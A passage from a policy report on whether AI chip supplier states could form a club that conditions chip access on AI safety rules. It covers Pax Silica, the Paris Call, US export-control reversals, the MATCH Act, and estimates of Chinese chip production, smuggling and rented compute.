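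Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the ten countries agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a "shared endeavour". They plan five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists as innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Export controls would fit best in the last group, but no group is dedicated to model testing or the risks of frontier AI.

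The ten also adopted common definitions. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), sensitive technologies are the software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Shared definitions are useful because governments can't enforce a common rule until they agree on what it covers, and COCOM's members spent much of its existence arguing over which goods to control. The definition addresses the risk of technology reaching the wrong people, not the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control, which involves no transfer. Radar Digital adds that the declaration creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty obligations, and leaves specific measures to later decisions by each government.

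### What membership is worth

Membership in Pax Silica seems to make little difference. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes "allies", who help build the supply chain and are tied into it financially and militarily, from "clients", who just buy from it. Clients can still get chips, servers and models, on American terms. Washington wants that market to be as large as possible, because sales of older chips pay for the next generation. It applied the same logic to China in December 2025, when it decided to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200.

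The institute expects the difference to show in a crisis, when allies would be supplied first. A government worried about a war over Taiwan might value that priority a good deal. But it would help only in a shortage, and nobody knows whether allies would actually get it, because the declaration doesn't promise it.

Membership doesn't exempt a state from American export controls, either. Singapore, a founding member of the partnership, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the American rule on rented computing took effect. It requires a licence for chips bound for Singapore, though many non-members face no such requirement. The US had reason to include Singapore, which is a known route for chips on their way to China.

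Washington mostly asks its partners to align with it. In August 2026 The Next Web reported on a draft American letter stating that signatories could not also join China's rival AI framework. Bills in Congress such as the MATCH Act would press the other states that make chipmaking equipment to tighten their export controls on China.

Both are conditions in the ordinary sense, so the United States is clearly willing to set terms for its technology partnerships. This answers one objection to the club proposals, that no supplier would risk offending its customers. It doesn't show whether Washington would use its influence for safety rather than for other goals.

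### Money and projects

Bean defends Pax Silica as the best available way to keep the American lead in technology. He likes its hub-and-spoke form, in which each partner makes its own deals with Washington, because partners have different things to offer. He concedes that it has produced "few tangible outcomes", and lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. He wrote after the June summit that he hoped for concrete investments, mineral contracts or money from Congress by the first anniversary in December.

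Pax Silica had produced little by then. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Officials hoped to add private and sovereign-wealth money, and possible investors include SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. Bureaucracy Times found no evidence in the records it examined that Congress had appropriated the $250 million or that the department had spent any of it. Helberg also announced Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University.

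PaxPass, a cargo-checking system that will start in Panama, is the project most relevant to a safety club. It is meant to combine cryptographic proof of a shipment's contents with automated risk scoring, and to speed trusted shipments through customs. The United States has promised up to $50 million for it. Applications closed on 20 August, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or started work. Bean notes that the same data could help enforce export controls on finished AI chips. He adds that a second phase might include India and Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica when he wrote.

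In February 2026 G42, the Emirati company that received chips under the November 2025 approvals, proposed a more ambitious system, according to Middle East AI News. It would continuously show where American chips in G42's data centres are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The UAE presented a similar plan at the June summit as a model for other partners.

The UAE case suggests that chip importers may accept monitoring, although the UAE had strong commercial reasons to offer it, since Washington had long worried that chips sold there would leak to China. The arrangement also relies on a company vouching for its own data centres rather than on an independent inspector. The main gap is that G42 and Washington define authorised use as use by approved customers. With a different list of permitted uses, the same system could in principle check for unreported training runs,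 although it would still be technically difficult to see what a chip computes.

### Growth before restriction

Any move by the members towards common safety rules should show up in the second document from June 2026, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*. The ministry's copy of the statement lists "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation" as the first shared priority, and the signatories aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They also want to expand access to computing power, encourage both open and closed models, ease the flow of venture capital and look into exporting AI systems together.

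MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text is a little softer, because the signatories never promise to avoid strict rules and they speak of "secure and trusted" AI. But Helberg left little doubt about the intention when he said at the launch that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

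This is nearly the opposite of what the club's advocates want, since 35 governments say they favour light limits and more chips. Nothing a member has signed requires it to make its companies run safety tests.

A signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration could also regulate AI strictly without breaching it. The EU and South Korea have both signed, and both have laws that place safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Those laws might someday be a starting point for common rules, but for now they apply at home. Neither the EU nor South Korea makes sales of chips or chipmaking equipment depend on whether the buyer's country has similar laws.

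The Atlantic Council comes closest to suggesting a change of course. It argues that even an "innovation-first coalition still needs standards", and that Pax Silica could become a "de facto global AI regulatory zone". Its reasons are commercial, since an American product built for one set of rules may not be ready for sale under another. Common standards adopted to ease exports could still include safety requirements, just as car makers run crash tests partly because large markets require them. But the standards could just as well be only as strict as the least demanding member wants, and the June statement points in that direction.

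### The Paris Call

In a different setting, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

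The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. It covers some of the right subjects, but the country that designs most AI chips is missing, and nobody loses access to anything by ignoring it. Pax Silica includes most of the suppliers but none of the safety promises. The Paris Call was signed on a Monday, and Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration the following Sunday.

To merge the two, the Paris signatories would have to replace "where appropriate" with a rule that an inspector could check, and the Pax Silica governments would have to refuse sales to friendly countries that broke it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted outside testing in principle, so a binding rule might require less change from them than from Google or Meta, and they might welcome having it apply to their competitors too. It is less clear that the American government would impose such a rule,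 since it tells members of its own partnership to put growth first.

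## Would the supplier states stay together?

The supplier states would probably stay together in refusing some technology to China, because they share a security interest and the United States can put heavy pressure on the others. Safety rules would be harder to agree on and keep. Members would have to turn away friendly customers and restrain their own companies, and the United States has changed its own terms for selling chips several times in two years.

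### Free-riding inside the core

When a supplier refuses a sale, its companies lose the revenue, but every country shares any gain in safety. Suppose a club has five members. Each member that stops selling to a rule-breaking country loses 8 units a year in sales and gives every member, itself included, added safety worth 2 units. One refusal is therefore worth 10 units to the group, but the state that refuses gets back only 2 of the 8 it loses. If all five refuse, each comes out ahead by 2, but a member that keeps selling while the other four refuse comes out ahead by 8.

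The temptation to break ranks is strongest where members compete. If SK Hynix stops selling memory to a country, Samsung or Micron can take its customers. In 2023, when China was about to bar Micron from important infrastructure, the US government reportedly asked South Korea to discourage its companies from filling the gap. South Korean officials said the decision was up to the companies. ASML has no rival that could take its EUV sales, but the Netherlands bears all the losses from refusing to sell, and the buyer knows which country to blame.

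Members have more reason to keep the rules because they deal with one another year after year. Suppose it takes a year to catch a cheat, and the club then dissolves. Cheating brings 8 units once, while complying brings 2 a year for as long as the club lasts, so complying is better only for a member that expects the club to last more than four years. A member that expects two and a half years would gain only 5 units by complying. In practice the other members might forgive a cheat rather than lose the club, which would make cheating more attractive.

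### The four allied suppliers

**The Netherlands** controls EUV lithography through ASML. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, according to Faisal, down from about 36% in 2024. A fifth of its 2025 sales would have been about €6.5 billion. The country is also exposed to Chinese retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government accepts export controls in principle but insists on deciding them itself. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated this in Beijing on 25 November, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026).

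**Japan** supplies wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and many of the machines that work alongside ASML's. Tokyo Electron, its largest equipment maker, earned about 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML now expects to earn there. China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. In 2024 Toyota reportedly told Japanese officials it feared losing Chinese minerals if Japan tightened its chip controls, so a company that makes no chips had reason to oppose them. The Japanese government has said since 2023 that its controls prevent military use and target no particular country.

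**South Korea** makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. China and Hong Kong bought about half of its chip exports in 2024, though factories there build many of those chips into products for other markets. In 2025 Washington withdrew its open-ended exemptions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants in China, then approved new equipment for them for 2026 only. Beijing could also put pressure on those plants or on other South Korean businesses. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed many of Lotte's supermarkets in China. Seoul has signed Pax Silica but has generally tried to avoid choosing between its two largest trading partners.

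**Taiwan** has the least to lose in sales. TSMC earned about 11% of its 2024 revenue from customers in China and about 70% from customers in North America. The military danger is much greater, since China claims the island, which would be vulnerable to a blockade because it imports nearly all its energy. Taiwan's government put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own export-control list in June 2025. But in October 2025 it rejected an American proposal to move half of its chip production for the US market to the United States.

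A rule that costs Taiwan little could be expensive for Japan. Retaliation would also often hurt different companies from the ones that lose sales.

### The United States changes its terms

No club could work well without the United States, but Washington can restrict or allow sales of most AI chips on its own. Its recent decisions have both restricted and allowed sales to China.

| Date | Decision |
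|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stops sales |
| August 2025 | H20 sales may resume in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to review H200 applications one by one |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |
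| December 2026 | Congress is close to banning sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months |

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing restricted imports to depend less on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

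If the tariff applied to the full price, those sales would have brought the US Treasury about $600 million. Taiwan made the processors and got no share. An ally that Washington asks to give up sales in China can fairly point out that Washington was collecting money from US sales there.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department skipped the usual notice and public comment for its new rule on data centres. It announced the rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly, hour-long meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. A trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in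 Miami in December.

The US and China may have made some progress on safety. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence. But EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology, so the guardrails were probably a statement of intent.

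Such reversals would damage a safety club in two ways. First, a buyer has little reason to pass costly safety laws if its access depends on the next summit or trade deal, and nothing in the table happened because China had changed how it regulates AI. Second, the other suppliers would expect the club to be short-lived, and in the example above that expectation alone makes a member cheat when it would otherwise comply.

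Congress may make policy steadier. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, the bill containing the Blackwell ban, would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That would make it harder for a president to trade chips for something else. It would also require the allies to satisfy two branches of the American government.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is meant to stop allied companies from selling what American companies can't. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

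Servicing matters because machines already in Chinese factories need parts and skilled engineers. An earlier version would have banned servicing restricted machines. According to Faisal, the negotiated text would still let companies such as ASML service them with American permission.

Lawmakers plan to attach the MATCH Act, like the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which was still pending on 4 December. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) says a vote is expected in mid-December and there is almost no chance of defeating the MATCH Act while it is part of that bill. Dutch diplomats are therefore concentrating on getting the Act removed from the bill.

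The Dutch objections are unusually blunt. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) quotes trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma as saying, "We will not simply be told what to do." If the bill passes, he intends to ask the American government not to enforce it. Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (Reuters, 2026). *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the parliament told Congress the bill could weaken the technological lead it is supposed to protect.

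Other Europeans have sided with the Dutch. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export controls, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). French president Emmanuel Macron, standing beside Jetten, called for solidarity with any member state under economic pressure. Chen (2026) notes in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* that Macron didn't name the United States.

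### Forcing allies or bargaining with them

Supporters of the MATCH Act have a serious argument that its 150-day deadline would give Chinese chipmakers less time to stock up on foreign machines, as they did in 2023 while Japan and the Netherlands were preparing their controls. The Act would also deal with free-riding directly, since an ally that refused to act would lose the sales anyway.

But such a threat gives allied companies a reason to remove American parts from their machines, because those parts help bring the machines under American law. It also leaves the allies with no say in the rules. They would have to follow Washington when it tightened its controls, and nothing would stop Washington from loosening them for its own companies a month later.

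Negotiated rules take longer and may end up weaker, as COCOM's long disputes showed. But they could also bind the United States, which is their main advantage for a safety club. Safety rules also require governments to do more than refuse licences. Governments have to hire inspectors, test models and share their findings, and an unwilling government could do all of this badly without openly breaking a rule.

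The two approaches can overlap. The 150-day period leaves time to negotiate, and the softer terms on servicing suggest that Congress will bargain. The Netherlands might adopt similar controls under its own law and present them as a Dutch decision, much as it did in 2023.

### When a core member breaks the rules

If an American developer skipped a safety test that the club requires and the US government did nothing, the other members could in theory stop American AI development by withholding processors, memory and lithography machines. But each would hesitate. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands could refuse to ship new lithography machines, but factories would keep producing chips for years with the machines they already have.

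A veto would make things worse, because the accused state could block its own punishment. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by having a ruling take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to drop it. But the United States then blocked the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019 a country that loses a case has been able to leave it unresolved by appealing to a panel with no judges.

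Smaller penalties are more believable. The club could publish the violation, and members could keep the developer's models off their markets until the developer carried out the test. That would cost the company money without interrupting anyone's chip supply. A market ban would do little about a government's secret military project, which has no foreign customers.

The best protection may be American law. If Congress made the tests compulsory, regulators and courts could enforce them against a company that skipped one. O'Keefe's proposal is supposed to work this way in every member state, but it fails if the government itself wants the rule broken.

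### Voting, compensation and shared licences

If every decision needs unanimous consent, one member can block a new control or protect a friendly country. With simple majority voting, three of five members could tell the Netherlands to give up sales, at no cost to themselves. One compromise would be to refuse chips to non-compliant countries by default and require four votes out of five for an exception. No single state could then grant an exception or prevent one. A member accused of a violation would not vote on its own case.

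Compensation could make refusals easier to accept. ASML keeps a little over half of its revenue after production costs, so losing €6.5 billion in sales would cost it about €3.5 billion before any savings elsewhere. A 2% levy on $200 billion of AI chip sales would raise $4 billion, which is roughly enough. The loss might be smaller, because other customers could buy some of the machines. But companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their losses, and voters might dislike paying one of Europe's richest firms for sales it didn't make. A fund for chip companies also wouldn't help a Dutch carmaker that lost its supply of rare earths. To help companies like that, members would need to promise to share scarce materials or respond to retaliation together.

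Shared licensing would limit the United States most. National laws could forbid large exports of AI chips to non-compliant countries unless a joint office also approved them. Under such laws, Washington could not have opened H200 sales alone. The other suppliers could press for this by copying the American foreign direct product rule and claiming control over chips made with their machines. Under a Dutch version, selling a chip printed with ASML's equipment to China would need the Dutch government's permission. Washington would object for much the same reasons that the Dutch object to the MATCH Act.

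All of these arrangements would require the United States to accept limits on its own freedom to sell. It might accept them in return for dependable support from its allies, whose cooperation it now has to win again with each new control. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power can gain by limiting its own coercion, which supports this possibility, but no American government has offered such a deal on chips.

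### Could common security be enough?

There is a good case that the group would survive without elaborate institutions. Stan notes that the Dutch also protested in 2023 but still introduced controls that year and have tightened them several times since. Even while attacking the MATCH Act, Jetten said that Europe and the United States need each other. ASML depends on a light source made in California, and three of the four allied suppliers depend on American military protection. China's share of ASML's revenue has also fallen by almost half in two years, so each new restriction costs the company less than it would have before.

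All of this evidence concerns withholding technology from a military rival. A safety club would sometimes have to refuse chips to a friendly country, such as India or the UAE, that had failed to regulate its AI developers. Fear of China gives the suppliers no reason to do that and may discourage it, since the refused country could turn to Chinese suppliers. American pressure on the other suppliers would work only if the US government wanted the safety rules, and it couldn't make the US government itself follow them.

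## Could excluded states obtain enough computing power anyway?

Excluded states could probably get enough computing power to run good AI models, and China could continue training its own. Matching the American frontier would be much harder, because analysts expect Chinese chip production to stay far behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, so China may still develop models that pass a given threshold of danger, even if a chip shortage keeps it behind the United States.

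### Chinese chip production

Outsiders can't count Huawei's chips directly, so most published figures are company plans or analysts' models. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites an unconfirmed Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds. Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025, but half of its total comes from a reported Huawei plan for one chip model, so its agreement with the Journal's figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

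Estimates based on satellite pictures are closer to measurements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such pictures and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on paper, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 next year. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips. Its current system connects 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans one with 8,192. Huawei's software is also less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete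 a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress's lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American production. Assumptions about memory could explain much of the difference, since Epoch AI's estimate falls to about 0.5% if it counts only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

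### The memory bottleneck

Processor dies are no longer the scarcest input. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would have enough capacity for Ascend production by the end of 2025. HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it abroad before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Its estimate for 2026 depends on four sources of memory:

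| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Even the 240,000 figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said who makes the HBM it ships.

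Prices also point to a shortage. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei raised the price of the HBM version of the Ascend 950 by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. A B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend at the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, and more than six times as much at the new price.

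### Yields and lithography

SMIC also wastes more silicon than TSMC. In May 2025 the securities firm Mizuho estimated that only about 30% of 910Cs came out usable, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. The 910C's dies measure about 6.65 cm², so a 30% yield implies a D of about 0.18. At the same defect rate, a 4 cm² die, the size Huawei chose for the Ascend 950, would yield about 48%. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue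 this year*.

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print each fine layer in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. China has begun to make its own advanced DUV machines, as Li reported in July (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

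China's EUV prototype had produced no chips by August. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's commercial machines use 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) reports that the source is three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of a lithography machine. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography to matter before 2030.

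Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it is most of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by about the end of 2025. China could therefore have a large amount of compute even if it remained far behind.

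### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains its estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its researchers added up the chips in cases alleged by indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised that to about 530,000. Separately, they estimated how many dealers sell such chips in China and how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The overall estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

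Customs data are a partial check on estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The middle estimate of smuggling, 660,000, is about three-quarters of what Huawei will probably produce in 2026, so smuggling has made a real difference to China's supply.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newsletter's estimates, in H100-equivalents, are:

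| Source | Middle estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data from public companies |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | A simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known overseas data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
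| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models. In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work and again got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it acknowledges that both figures could be wrong. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are commercially available to rent. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for Chinese rentals would be about a ninth of that rentable compute.

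The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay shouldn't matter much for training, since the chips that have to exchange data constantly are in the same building.

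Rented chips are also the part of China's supply that a club could cut off fastest. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, ending all rentals would remove about a third of China's compute at once, while the chips already in China would keep running. The American rule of November 2026 is a step in this direction, but it's too recent to have shown results.

A smaller excluded country might turn to Huawei. An order for 10,000 Ascend chips would take less than 1% of Huawei's expected 2026 output, so Beijing could supply a few favoured customers even during a shortage. Large buyers would have more trouble. To match the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for the Emirati company G42, Huawei would have to supply roughly 240,000 Ascend 950s, about a sixth of its annual output. For now, denial would most affect countries with big plans for data centres.

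### Cheaper training

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, writes that the requirement falls by half about every eight months. That is close to the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty. If an excluded country can use only a fraction f of the compute that the leader used for a model, it has to wait for the requirement to fall by that much:

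delay in months = 8 × log₂(1/f)

With a tenth of the leader's compute, the country would wait about 27 months. If its own supply also doubled every year, the wait would be about 16 months. The formula assumes that new algorithms spread to everyone, and it ignores what a follower can learn from the leader's finished model. DeepSeek needed less time, releasing R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, which performed about as well. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how.

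Many safety proposals set a fixed threshold, such as Belfield's 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 81,000 H100s could complete a training run of that size in about two weeks. Huawei's Inner Mongolia data centre might need a month or more because its software is weaker, but it has enough chips. Denying China more chips therefore can't reliably keep it below this threshold, though it can still keep China from training models as large as the biggest American ones and from running as many experiments to find better algorithms.

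### Running models and releasing their weights

Developers now use a larger share of their compute to run finished models, including agents that work on a task for hours. This makes chips valuable even to a country that trains no models. A country with 10,000 chips can run about a hundredth as many copies of a model as one with a million, so a shortage limits how widely its companies, army or criminals can use AI.

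Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on its arithmetic power, which helps weaker suppliers. Nvidia's H20, designed to satisfy the American limits, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM, compared with 1% measured by arithmetic power. Gomes also cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

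As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest publicly released American models. Once a model's weights are published, no supplier can take them back. A country that has lost its chip supply can download the model and run it on whatever chips it has, and smaller versions work on ordinary computers. Open-weight models therefore raise the substitution share s in the earlier model of who would join the club, especially for the small importers that seemed easiest to recruit.

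Released weights also weaken rules about training. A government might require safety tests before a large training run, but users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with very little computation. Gomes cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough. Companies that let customers retrain closed models face a similar problem, but they can monitor those customers or cut them off. A chip club would therefore need a separate rule on which models developers in member countries may release, and it could not directly control releases from China.

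### Have the export controls worked?

Supporters of the American export controls in place since 2022 argue that the controls have slowed China and given Washington something to bargain with. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei won't close the gap by 2027. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about a lack of compute. According to Egan, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the H200 sales Washington approved could give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself this year, which makes the sales a substantial offer if Beijing wants the chips.

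Critics reply that the controls are creating a rival supply chain. Chatham House argues that software improvements have made it outdated to see chips as a permanent chokepoint. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) links Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect foreign chips to almost disappear from the Chinese market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips already run popular open-weight models and are beginning to train them.

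A 90% share of the home market is weak evidence, since Huawei and its Chinese competitors could reach it because Nvidia had left, even if buyers still couldn't get enough chips. China's drive to make its own chips began years before 2022. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted imports, which suggests that relaxing the controls now wouldn't end that drive. But the earlier controls may well have helped convince Beijing that it couldn't depend on American suppliers.

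The evidence through 2026 favours the supporters on the first point, because China is clearly short of chips. The critics' main claim is about the 2030s, and several developments would help to test it:

| What to watch | Sign that leverage is lasting | Sign that it is running out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | Output misses forecasts and Ascend prices stay high | Output grows as forecast and prices fall |
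| Chinese buyers | They choose Nvidia whenever both governments allow it | They choose Chinese chips even when Nvidia's are available |
| Training | The best Chinese models still need Nvidia chips | Several developers train leading models on Chinese chips alone |
| Lithography | EUV machines remain prototypes | A Chinese EUV machine produces chips commercially |
| Exports | Huawei can barely supply China | Huawei delivers large systems abroad |

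Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will go from 30,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. The Chinese company Meituan says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

These signs would show whether the leverage is fading, but not whether the controls caused it to fade. To test that, researchers could compare China's progress in controlled technology with its progress in older chips that anyone may sell it. If China advanced equally fast in both after 2022, the controls probably weren't the main cause.

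### The timing problem

The suppliers' leverage is probably greatest now, but governments haven't yet agreed on any safety rules to enforce with it, and the tools for checking compliance aren't ready. Ansari warns that the chip industry may become less concentrated in about the time it takes to develop the most useful checks. If companies began work in January 2027 on a secure way to count a chip's operations, Ansari's figures imply that the feature would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Supplier states might lose the power to require the feature at any time from about 2032.

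Belfield's plan makes access to chips depend on safety only in its last phase, when an excluded country may have more alternatives to the club's chips. A club could instead set simple conditions early, such as reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors, and tighten them as the technology improves. The early rules would miss some violations, and buyers might object to conditions that the club could later tighten.

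Suppliers can also weaken their leverage by using it for purposes unrelated to AI safety. Each time a government withholds chips to win a trade concession, it gives buyers another reason to look for a different supplier.

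## How would the club fit with United Nations bodies?

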